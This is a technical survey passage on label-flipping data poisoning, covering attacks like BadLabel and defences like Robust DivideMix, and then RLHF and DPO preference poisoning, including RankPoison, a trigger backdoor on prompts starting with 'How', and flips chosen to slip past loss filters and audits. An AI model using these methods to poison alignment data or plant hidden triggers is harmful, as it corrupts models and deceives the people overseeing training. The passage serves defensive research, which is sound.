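Zhang and colleagues used the same type of network for the attack and all the methods, and ran each BadLabel experiment five times. Unless noted otherwise, the accuracies here are from the best epoch of each run. They overstate how well the methods would work in practice, sometimes by a lot, because a defender has no correctly labelled test set for picking that epoch. With 60% BadLabel flips on CIFAR-10, for example, DivideMix scored 28.4% at its best epoch but averaged 16.2% over the last ten. The next table compares three kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 at a flip rate of 40%.

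| Method | Symmetric | Instance-dependent | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 78.9% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | 84.8% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.1% | 85.8% | 58.4% |
| ELR | 91.3% | 82.1% | 62.6% |
| ProMix | 97.0% | 91.3% | 48.4% |
| SOP | 95.6% | 83.3% | 66.3% |

ELR penalizes a network for moving away from its own early predictions. SOP gives each training example extra parameters that can account for a wrong label. ProMix, like DivideMix, trains on some images without their labels.

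Instance-dependent noise hurts ordinary training barely more than symmetric noise does, but it makes noise-robust methods less effective. DivideMix's advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 15 points under symmetric noise to 7 under instance-dependent noise, and it disappears under BadLabel. Co-teaching falls below ordinary training under instance-dependent noise. ProMix had the highest accuracy of the 11 methods under both symmetric and instance-dependent noise but the lowest under BadLabel, so a defender who chose a method by its results on accidental noise could have chosen the worst one against this attack.

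The flip rate matters just as much.

| Method (CIFAR-10, BadLabel) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.8% | 58.8% | 39.6% | 17.8% |
| Co-teaching | 80.4% | 56.8% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| DivideMix | 84.8% | 58.4% | 28.4% | 6.9% |
| ProMix | 95.0% | 48.4% | 24.9% | 9.5% |
| SOP | 85.0% | 66.3% | 42.6% | 12.7% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, six of the 11 methods beat ordinary training by more than five points, and ProMix was only about two points less accurate than under symmetric noise. At 60%, only SOP clearly beat ordinary training, by three points. As in the example of the 20 trucks, a loss filter can do worse than no defence by discarding correct labels. At 80%, DivideMix was less accurate than guessing, which would give 10%.

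The pattern was less severe on CIFAR-100. At a 40% flip rate, DivideMix scored 42.7%, well below its 75.0% under symmetric noise but above the 35.4% for ordinary training. RoG, which fits a simple statistical model to the features a trained network extracts, did best. It averaged 58.6% over the last ten epochs, almost the same as its 60.8% under symmetric noise. On handwritten digits at the same flip rate, DivideMix scored 64.8%, below the 74.4% for ordinary training.

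The attacker doesn't seem to need to know the defender's architecture. Zhang and colleagues designed the CIFAR-10 flips with a residual network and also tested them on a DenseNet, which connects its layers differently. At a 40% flip rate, DivideMix scored 57.1% and ordinary training 57.5%. The flips probably transfer because the same images are easy for different networks.

### Robust losses with and without a test

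Only a few of the 11 methods work mainly by changing the loss. Peer loss subtracts the loss on randomly mismatched images and labels, so a model gains nothing by guessing common labels. Negative label smoothing gives every class except the labeled one a slightly negative weight in the training target. T-Revision corrects the loss with an estimated transition matrix. At a 20% flip rate, peer loss scored 75.3%, negative label smoothing 78.8%, and T-Revision 77.0%, all close to the 76.8% for ordinary training. At 40%, all three scored slightly below ordinary training.

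The experiment didn't include mean absolute error, generalized cross-entropy, the unhinged loss or the asymmetric losses, so it doesn't directly test the theorems about them. It also left out confident learning and margin ranking. The general bound on arbitrary flips is too weak to predict the result for mean absolute error, because it allows the model to misclassify 80% of the training images at a 20% flip rate and sets no limit at flip rates of 25% or more. Mean absolute error favours the majority label among similar images, so a model trained with it would probably learn BadLabel's clusters as well.

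### A defence that reverses the losses

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence, Robust DivideMix. On CIFAR-10 with BadLabel, it warms up for only four epochs, so that it can act while the wrong labels still have lower losses than the correct ones. It then changes every given label Y′ in the direction that raises the loss:

Ỹ = Y′ + λ ∇ ℓ(Y′, f(X)).

With cross-entropy, this adds −λ log p to the entry for each class, and the class with the largest entry becomes the new label. The label therefore changes if the current label's probability is more than e^(1/λ) times that of the least likely class. For λ = 0.8, the value used at a 40% flip rate, the factor is about 3.5. Two images with invented probabilities show the effect.

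| | Truck wrongly labelled "deer" | Unusual deer, correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | deer 0.90, truck 0.09, frog 0.01 | deer 0.50, horse 0.30, frog 0.20 |
| Loss on the given label | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Label after the change | frog | deer |
| Loss on that label | 4.61 | 0.69 |

The images with the most confident predictions now have the highest losses. Early in training on BadLabel, these images are mostly wrongly labelled, so a split by loss keeps the correct labels and discards the wrong ones. The defence in effect repeats the attack's rule, which also selected images with an extremely unlikely class. Under ordinary noise, the images with confident predictions are mostly correctly labelled, so the same step would discard correct labels.

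Robust DivideMix uses this step only for its first split. In later epochs it splits by the unchanged losses, but only if the two-curve fit converges within a set number of iterations, which suggests that the losses form two groups. Otherwise it keeps the previous split.

On CIFAR-10, Robust DivideMix scored 92.1% at a 20% flip rate, 86.7% at 40% and 76.5% at 60%, recovering most of the lost accuracy. Both new parts contributed, since accuracy at 40% fell to 60.2% without the label changes and to 53.5% without the convergence check. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller until the flip rate reached 60%, where Robust DivideMix scored 41.8% and DivideMix 19.2%. ProMix did better at 20% on CIFAR-10, and RoG did better at 20% and 40% on CIFAR-100. At 80%, Robust DivideMix also largely failed, scoring 27.4% on CIFAR-10 and 21.5% on CIFAR-100.

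On other types of noise, how much accuracy Robust DivideMix loses relative to DivideMix depends on the type. Under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it stayed within a point of DivideMix up to a rate of 60%, but at 80% it scored 61.6% against 82.0%. With 40% of labels flipped to similar classes, it scored 86.9% against 94.2%. It was about as accurate as DivideMix on two datasets with real labelling errors. It scored 92.7% against 92.6% on CIFAR-10N (CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators) and 74.1% against 74.8% on Clothing1M, a set of clothing images from the internet.

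These figures also depend on settings that would be hard for a defender to choose. Zhang and colleagues used a different λ for ordinary noise and for most of the BadLabel flip rates, and the table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when λ doesn't suit the noise.

| λ | Symmetric noise, average over four rates | BadLabel 20% | BadLabel 40% | BadLabel 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.5% | 87.2% | 70.3% | 45.3% |
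| 0.5 | 81.3% | 92.1% | 80.1% | 52.3% |
| 0.8 | 74.5% | 86.8% | 86.7% | 50.5% |
| 1.0 | 70.1% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 76.5% |

A defender who doesn't know whether there has been an attack, or how large it was, can't expect the headline results. One who expected ordinary noise and chose λ = 0.2 would do better than ordinary training on BadLabel at rates of up to 60%, though by less than six points at 60%. At 80%, the same choice gave 6.1% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for ordinary training. A defender who prepared for 60% flips and faced 20% would get 70.5%, six points below ordinary training.

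### From 10,000 flips to a realistic attack

At the lowest rate tested, 20%, BadLabel flips 10,000 of 50,000 labels, while the published backdoor attack on trucks changes 1,500, or 3%. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could do serious harm with a small number of BadLabel flips, but they didn't test this. If accuracy under ordinary training kept following the share of correct labels, flipping 3% of them would lower it by about three points. Several tools' good results at 20% also suggest that BadLabel would do little overall damage at 3%. However, the experiments measured only overall accuracy, so they don't rule out a successful attack that aims a small set of flips at one group of images.

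The attacker also needs correct labels for the whole dataset before training the network that selects the flips. Someone inside a labelling company might have them, but a crowd worker would not.

BadLabel is also weaker than a worst case because its flips come from an ordinary network trained on correct labels, and every method was tested on the same type of flips. An attacker who knew that the defender used ProMix could search for flips that ProMix handles badly, so ProMix's 95% at a 20% flip rate isn't a lower limit. Robust DivideMix wasn't tested against an attack designed for it either. Since it treats the most confident predictions as suspect, an obvious attack would flip the labels of images on which the network is only moderately confident.

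Other ways of choosing the flips can do much less harm. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, flipped the 25% of CIFAR-10 labels with the largest gradients in a separately trained network, mostly labels that are hard for the network to fit. Ordinary training ended at 74.9% accuracy, only three points below its result with random flips at the same rate, and DivideMix reached 84.8%. The loss of a single small, briefly trained network still separated flipped from clean labels well, with an AUROC of 0.93. Ranking by average margin also worked, since only about 0.1% of the labels in the highest-margin quarter of the data were wrong.

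DivideMix also scored 84.8% under BadLabel at 20%, but with a different network, so the two experiments don't show which pattern is worse at lower rates. They do show that choosing hard images is a poor strategy against a loss filter. The strategy can be very effective against methods that speed up training, such as sampling examples in proportion to their gradients. When Horváth and colleagues used this standard method, 83% of the samples had wrong labels and the network ended up guessing.

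They also developed a defence that trains three small networks briefly and ranks the examples by loss in each. A wrong label tends to rank near the top in all three, while the rank of a correctly labelled borderline example varies. Sampling the examples with varying ranks more often gave 84.5% on the same flips, in about a fifth of DivideMix's training time. But the method relies on wrong labels usually having higher losses than correct ones early in training. BadLabel reversed that order at a 40% flip rate, so this defence would probably fail there as well.

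### Flips chosen anew at every training step

In distributed training, many workers compute gradients on their own data and a server averages them to update a shared model. A malicious worker who can send any gradient can do great damage. If the worker can only change labels, it has fewer options, because every gradient must come from a real image paired with some class.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, tested how much damage this weaker attacker can do. At each step, the attacker looks for flips that make the averaged gradient agree as little as possible with the honest gradient Δ. For a linear classifier with one row of weights per class, changing the label of image x from y to c reduces the agreement in proportion to

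⟨Δ_c − Δ_y, x⟩,

where Δ_c is the row of the honest gradient for class c. The averaged gradient is a sum over examples, so the flips within one step don't affect each other's contributions. The attacker can simply make the flips with the largest values, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for that step. The proof doesn't extend to the damage after many steps, where early flips change the model and therefore the value of later ones.

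The experiments used logistic regression and a two-layer network, trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with the attacker flipping between 5% and 45% of the labels in each batch. The chosen flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. Two standard defences for distributed training, which replace the average with a median or drop extreme values, didn't stop the attack. Against these defences, it was nearly as damaging as Little-is-Enough, an established attack in which malicious workers send gradients of their own design. Checking the size of the gradients wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker's gradients were on average within 3% of the size of the honest ones.

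Access to many labels helped the attacker more than permission to flip a large share of a few. Suppose an attacker can make 50 flips in a batch of 1,000. If it controls 500 labels, it can choose the 50 most harmful flips among them, whereas if it controls only 100, it has to flip half of them, including some that do little harm. Colluding labellers with a fixed flip budget would therefore benefit from access to as much of the dataset as possible.

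The attacker in this experiment is much stronger than a crowd worker in other ways. It sees the model's parameters throughout training and can give the same image a different label each time it appears, which is impossible once the defender has collected a fixed set of labels. The models were also small, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi didn't test confident learning, loss filters or robust losses.

### Corrupted images as well as labels

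Some attackers can alter the examples as well as the labels. *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combined ordinary label noise with faint changes to the images, most of them designed to stop a network from learning anything useful. With 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix scored below 25% for five of the seven kinds of image change and between 63% and 71% for the other two. In the BadLabel experiments, it scored 94.8% at the same noise rate with unaltered images. The label errors were random, so this failure comes from the attack on the images, which a loss filter can't detect.

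Their own method, ERAT, trains on images that it has altered in harmful ways, and it scored between 82% and 86% in the same tests. On clean data it scored 93.8%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. ERAT also sets a quota for each class when the loss filter selects labels. In one dataset with 60% instance-dependent noise, a single class had received 27,634 of the 50,000 labels, and most of the examples with the lowest losses came from that class. Quotas help when errors are concentrated in one class, but they can't correct wrong labels that have the lowest losses within their class.

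### A pretrained network

All the networks in the main BadLabel experiments started from random parameters, whereas many classifiers today start from a network already trained on other data. A pretrained network has useful features before it sees any wrong labels, but these didn't protect RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, from chosen flips. Bal and colleagues fine-tuned it to tell positive from negative film reviews, with the labels of the most influential training reviews flipped. Accuracy fell substantially, and it fell further when more labels were flipped.

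## Flipped preference labels in language-model training

Chatbots learn partly from preference labels. A person or another model compares two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. The label is binary, so a flip can only swap the preferred and rejected answers, without changing either text.

Developers use these labels in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score answers, and a second training stage, usually with an algorithm called PPO, adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labels themselves. Both use the same loss on a gap z between the two answers:

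ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

For a reward model, z is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. For DPO,

z = β [ log π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − log π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ],

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π the probability that the model gives an answer, π_ref the same probability before this training, and β a constant. In both cases σ(z) is the predicted probability that the label favours y_w. A flip turns z into −z, so this is ordinary two-class classification with label noise.

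### One flip rate for every pair

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two corrections for noisy preferences. Conservative DPO, which practitioners already used, mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite one:

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z).

Their own robust DPO subtracts the second term and rescales:

[ (1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2ε).

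This is the backward correction described earlier, for a transition matrix whose off-diagonal entries are both ε. Both formulas use a single flip rate ε, below one half, for every pair regardless of its content. The theory assumes ε is known, but in practice Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation.

Suppose a model favours the better answer of a pair with z = 2, a probability of 0.88, and ε is 10%.

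| | Loss with the correct label | Loss with the flipped label | Average over random flips at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.33 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.33 | 1.93 | 0.49 |
| Robust DPO | −0.12 | 2.38 | 0.13 |

Only the robust DPO loss averages to the plain loss on the correct label. It lowers the loss when the label is right and raises it when the label is wrong, so the two changes cancel over many random flips.

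This works well in tests with random flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, flipping each label with a probability of 40%. A sentiment model then scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps on the noisy labels, robust DPO scored 0.99, plain DPO 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Plain DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94.

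The cancellation makes updates on flipped pairs worse. Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the robust loss equals ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). The extra term pushes the model towards the given label with constant strength, even when the model already fits that label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that robust DPO therefore takes a larger step in the wrong direction on a flipped pair than standard DPO does. They accept this because fewer than half the labels are flipped, so the updates are right on average.

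An attacker can make the preference labels wrong on average for one kind of prompt. In this example, the model can't tell the pairs in a group apart, the correct label always favours the same kind of answer, and ε is 30%. Minimizing each loss on the group gives these probabilities for the better answer.

| Share of the group flipped | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
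| 30% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Robust DPO exaggerates whichever label is in the majority, much as mean absolute error does. Conservative DPO pulls every prediction towards one half, which reduces the attack's effect but also weakens what the model learns from correct labels. An attacker who can flip 30% of all labels could flip 75% of those on 40% of the prompts. Even with ε set correctly to 0.3, robust DPO would then learn to give the wrong preference a probability of 1 on those prompts.

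Some attackers are well placed to flip preference labels. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a malicious training platform that selects the preference pairs on a chosen topic and reverses all or some of their labels before it trains the reward model.

### Making a chatbot long-winded

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, simulated a dishonest annotator who wants a model to give longer answers, since commercial services often charge by length. They flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 pairs labelled for harmlessness, and used it to train LLaMA-7B with RLHF.

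The RankPoison attack selects which preference labels to flip in three steps. It first keeps only pairs whose preferred answer is the shorter one. Of these, it keeps pairs whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, up to a quarter of the dataset. It then flips the pairs with the largest difference in length. The "random" baseline uses only the first step, so its flips are still partly targeted.

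| | Average answer length (tokens) | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips among eligible pairs | 74 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison after loss filtering | 77 | 65.3% | 12.0% |

The chosen flips advanced the attacker's goal more than the baseline did and damaged safety less, which makes them harder to notice. RankPoison kept both advantages at flip rates from 3% to 20%, but not at 1%. An attacker can also easily change the goal. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, the measured frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

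The last row of the table shows the results of loss-based filtering, in which Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss and retrained. The answers became shorter but were still much longer than with clean data, and a larger share of them were harmful than before filtering.

RankPoison's second step probably explains the weak result. Flipping a pair's label changes its loss by the gap z between the two scores. With a gap of 3, the loss rises from 0.05 to 3.05 and a filter will catch it, but with a gap of 0.2 it rises only from 0.60 to 0.80, which is normal in preference data. The clean reward model ranked only 69.9% of the safety test pairs correctly, so about 30% of correctly labelled pairs had a loss above 0.69. A filter that removes the 5% of pairs with the highest loss will therefore mostly remove correctly labelled pairs that are hard to rank, which could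 explain the loss of safety.

Hiding the flips limits the attack. Without the second step, answers grew to 116 tokens on average, but 16.7% of them were harmful, so ordinary safety tests would be more likely to reveal the problem. The attacker also needs to see the whole dataset, which few annotators can do. The attack worked as well with scores from a public moderation model, so a clean reward model isn't essential.

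Wang and colleagues also built a backdoor by flipping labels only on prompts that begin with "How". The attacked model gave longer answers than the clean one on 70% of these prompts and 54% of the others. The trigger is an ordinary word already in the data, so the attack didn't need to change any text.

Other attacks on reward models may need far fewer flips. According to *SAFER* (2025), Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that flipping 0.3% of preference labels can manipulate a model and get past conventional defences. They chose the flips either with gradients or by ranking pairs by distance. RankPoison did no better than its baseline at a 1% flip rate, so the share of labels an attacker must flip seems to depend heavily on the attack's goal and how the labels are chosen.

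### DPO, PPO and the 0.5% figure

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked the DPO training of three language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They first trained a model on clean labels, then chose the pairs with the largest z, where the model agreed most strongly with the correct label.

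Their best-known result is that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, is enough to make DPO produce harmful answers, compared with about 4% for PPO in earlier work. The attack flips the label and also adds a trigger to the end of each poisoned prompt, so an annotator who can only choose between answers couldn't carry it out. GPT-4 rated the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, the rating was 3.42 when the attacker selected which 0.5% of pairs to poison and 2.26 when the pairs were picked at random.

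With randomly chosen pairs, attacking DPO took 4% to 5% poisoned data, about as much as attacking PPO. Choosing pairs by their gap made attacks on DPO much more effective, whereas a similar choice had not helped in the earlier work on PPO.

The attack was much weaker when it changed only the labels. On Mistral 7B, flipping a chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which leaves binary labels with no information. That damage is severe, but 25% of the dataset is far more than 0.5%.

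These flips should also be easier to find than RankPoison's, because a pair with a large gap has a very high loss once its label is flipped. The best pairs to flip also depend on the model. Llama 2's most influential pairs had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who has to guess the victim's model would lose much of the advantage of choosing which pairs to flip.

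*Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes an attack that adds new preference pairs rather than flipping labels, so a defence that only checks existing labels doesn't address it. The attacker generates preferred answers that mention a chosen entity.

### Robust DPO on chosen flips

Two papers from 2026 make it possible to test the robust losses directly. The first, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), presents a fast way of choosing which labels to flip in a simplified kind of DPO. The model represents each answer by a fixed list of numerical features and learns only one weight per feature. If v is the difference between the features of the two answers, a correctly labelled pair contributes −β(1 − σ(z))v to the gradient, and a flipped pair contributes βσ(z)v. Flipping a label therefore changes the gradient by βv, whatever the current weights are.

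The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip on the gradient before training starts. To steer the model to a target, the attacker adds up the gradients of all pairs at the target weights, then looks for flips whose vectors cancel the sum, so that the gradient no longer moves the model away from the target. One of the attacks, BMP-A, chooses flips greedily, at each step flipping the pair whose vector is most closely aligned with what remains to be cancelled.

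By the same calculation, an attacker's flip shifts the gradient by βv/(1 − 2ε) under robust DPO, which is 2.5 times as much as under plain DPO when ε is 30%. Under conservative DPO, the flip shifts the gradient by (1 − 2ε)βv, which is 0.4 times as much as under plain DPO at the same ε.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) reports the experiment, which used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. It flipped 30% of the labels in one of three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest feature differences ("top-impact"), or with BMP-A, whose target was roughly the opposite of what a model would learn from the clean labels. Robust DPO used the correct flip rate in every case.

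The table gives the KL divergence from the model that plain DPO learns on clean labels, averaged over 5,000 new prompts with 100 candidate answers each. The divergence is zero for identical models.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact flips | BMP-A flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
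| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO had the lowest error of any method on random flips, a quarter of plain DPO's. Its error was twice plain DPO's on top-impact flips and nearly four times plain DPO's on BMP-A flips. Its weights ended up further from the clean solution than the attacker's target was. The flip rate was 30% throughout, so the reversal comes entirely from which labels were flipped.

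Dr. DPO, which *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced for flipped pairs, fails for a related reason. It is a soft version of loss-based filtering. At its default setting, it weights each pair in proportion to the probability the model gives the pair's label, so a label with probability 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with probability 0.1. Once the model has started to learn the attacker's labels, the correct labels that contradict them have a high loss and get less weight.

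WDPO ends up about as far from the clean solution without an attack as with one. For DPO with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the distance nearly doubles, from 0.069 without an attack to 0.130 under BMP-A, though that is still less than half of plain DPO's 0.289. Both methods end up further from the clean solution than plain DPO when the labels are clean or the flips are random.

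The results need some caution, partly because the model has 384 weights on top of frozen text features and is far simpler than a language model that changes during training. The distance measures departure from the clean model and doesn't directly measure answer quality. Yang and colleagues present the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not a realistic one. With ε at 5%, robust DPO would magnify each flip by a factor of only 1.11, so the correction should do much less harm. The comparison also omits conservative DPO. The gradient calculation suggests that it would withstand BMP-A better than robust DPO does, though it did worse than plain DPO on random flips.

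### Removing pairs without looking for flips

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called Trim-K, which removes the K pairs with the largest feature differences without trying to identify the wrong labels. K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Flipping a label doesn't change the size of a pair's feature difference, so an attacker who only flips labels can't influence which pairs Trim-K removes. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any K flips can move the gradient after this removal and, under further assumptions, a limit on how far those flips can move the model.

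Trim-K worked almost perfectly against top-impact flips, because the attack flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The remaining error of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and Trim-K has the same error on clean labels. Against BMP-A, it did worse than no defence. Only 42% of those flips were on the deleted pairs, compared with 30% for random flips, and the deletions also removed many correct labels. Adding the penalty to Trim-K reduced the error to 0.118, slightly better than the penalty alone.

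At lower flip rates, the defences can leave a model further from the clean model than plain DPO does. Yang and colleagues repeated the BMP-A experiment with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, using a different distance measure based on two answers per prompt. At 5% flips, plain DPO was 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean model, while the methods with a penalty were 0.023 to 0.039 away. At 20% and 30%, the penalty methods were closer than plain DPO on all three datasets.

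Another approach examines the meaning of the pairs. *SAFER* uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to rank preference labels by how much they influence a reward model's treatment of safety. The paper uses this ranking both to clean the data and to choose the few labels an attacker would flip.

### Honest disagreement

Some preference labels look wrong even though nobody made a mistake. If 60% of people prefer one answer, 40% of honest labels will favour the other. The loss already allows for this disagreement by treating each label as a random outcome with probability σ(z), and ε represents additional errors. Nobody can tell from a single label whether it reflects disagreement or an error.

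Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assumed a flip rate ε of 10% on Anthropic's dialogue data, without adding any flips. Robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO. This suggests that the labels contain some noise, but it doesn't show that 10% of them are wrong.

If two honest annotators each mislabel 10% of pairs independently, for example, they will disagree on 18% of them. A defender could pay for second labels on a random sample and check whether the disagreement rate is higher than that. The table shows the expected rate if an attacker has also flipped some of the original labels.

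| Labels flipped on purpose | Attack with this flip rate | Disagreement with a second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.0% |
| 0.3% | Wu and colleagues | 18.2% |
| 5% | RankPoison | 21.2% |
| 25% | Chosen flips against DPO, labels only | 34.0% |
| 30% | BMP-A | 37.2% |

The two largest attacks would be obvious. With 1,000 second opinions, chance moves the disagreement rate by about 1.2 points, so the defender could probably notice a 5% attack if they knew the rate of honest disagreement precisely. RankPoison would be harder to notice than the table implies, because it flips pairs whose answers are similar in safety, and honest people are likely to disagree about those pairs anyway. Distinguishing the 0.3% attack from honest disagreement would take about 160,000 second opinions, more than many preference datasets contain.

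Second opinions are much more informative if the defender samples the affected topic. If a platform had reversed every label on one topic, second opinions would disagree with 82% of those labels instead of 18%, and a few dozen pairs would be enough to detect the reversal.

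## Labelling errors and label attacks observed in practice

As the number of honest mistakes in a dataset rises, so does the number of labels an attacker can flip before a second opinion or an audit reveals the attack. Audits of real datasets have found error rates from a fraction of a per cent to about 20%.

### Wrong labels in ten standard datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for label errors in ten datasets used to test image, text and audio models. They flagged suspicious labels with confident learning, then had five Mechanical Turk workers check each flagged example, except in two very large datasets, where the workers checked only a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers upheld it. The table shows seven of the ten datasets.

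| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed wrong | Share confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
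| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

The ten datasets had an average error rate of 3.3%, and the workers confirmed that an average of 51% of the flagged labels they checked were wrong. Both averages weight every dataset equally, so MNIST's 10,000 digits count as much as QuickDraw's 50 million sketches.

The 3.3% is a lower limit because it counts only errors among the labels that confident learning flagged. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to review about 1,000 unflagged images, and they found a problem with 16% of the labels. That puts ImageNet's true error rate closer to 20% than to 6%. More than half of these problems were images that showed two of the classes, so the given label was incomplete but not false. If we count only images where the experts preferred the model's suggested label, confident learning flagged about 40% of the errors.

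Honest errors can also be systematic enough for a network to learn. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. None of the models had trained on these test images, so the large ones must have learned the same mistakes as a general pattern, much as networks do with an attacker's clustered flips.

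### Mistakes between look-alike classes

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, measured human error more directly. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, three workers per image, and compared the answers with the official labels. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions.

| Version of the labels | Wrong labels |
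|---|---|
| One worker per image | 17% to 18% |
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% |
| A wrong answer wherever any of the three gave one | 40.2% |

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, individual workers mislabelled 40.2% of the images. This is far above the 0.54% error rate that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed in the official CIFAR-10 test labels. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the workers earned a base rate of three cents per ten images. Error rates depend on how people collected the labels, so a defender can't take a normal rate from another dataset, even one with similar images.

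Workers mostly confuse classes that look alike. They mix up trucks and automobiles at a rate of roughly 25% to 30%, far more than any other pair, and mostly mislabel animals as other animals. They also favour "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer". The remaining errors are rare and spread fairly evenly, as in symmetric noise.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the true class alone explains the errors. They sorted the images of each class into five groups by appearance and compared the error rates of the groups. The rates differed far more than expected by chance (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), so the noise depends on the image as well as its class. Ordinary workers can therefore produce clusters of wrong labels within a class, so a cluster does not prove an attack.

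Human errors are also harder to train on than random errors with the same transition matrix. The next table uses the version with 40.2% wrong labels.

| Method | Accuracy, random errors with the same matrix | Accuracy, human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Co-teaching+ (a later version of Co-teaching) | 85.9% | 83.3% |
| DivideMix | 92.9% | 92.6% |

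This version resembles a restricted attack because it uses a wrong answer for every image that at least one worker mislabelled. DivideMix lost little accuracy on it, but scored only 58.4% when BadLabel flipped 40% of the labels, though on a different network. An attacker who can only pass on honest workers' mistakes therefore seems much less dangerous than one who can give any image any label.

### Hiding 1,500 flips among honest errors

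Suppose a dataset of 50,000 labels has the average error rate of 3.3%, or 1,650 accidental errors, and an audit flags all of them. Suppose also that reviewers confirm 51% of the flagged labels as errors, so the audit has flagged about 3,235 labels in total. An attacker then flips another 1,500 labels. The table shows what the reviewers would see if the audit caught every flip, and if it caught only 40%.

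| | No attack | Audit catches 40% of flips | Audit catches every flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels flagged | 3,235 | 3,835 | 4,735 |
| Confirmed wrong | 1,650 | 2,250 | 3,150 |
| Share of flags confirmed | 51% | 59% | 67% |
| Confirmed error rate | 3.3% | 4.5% | 6.3% |

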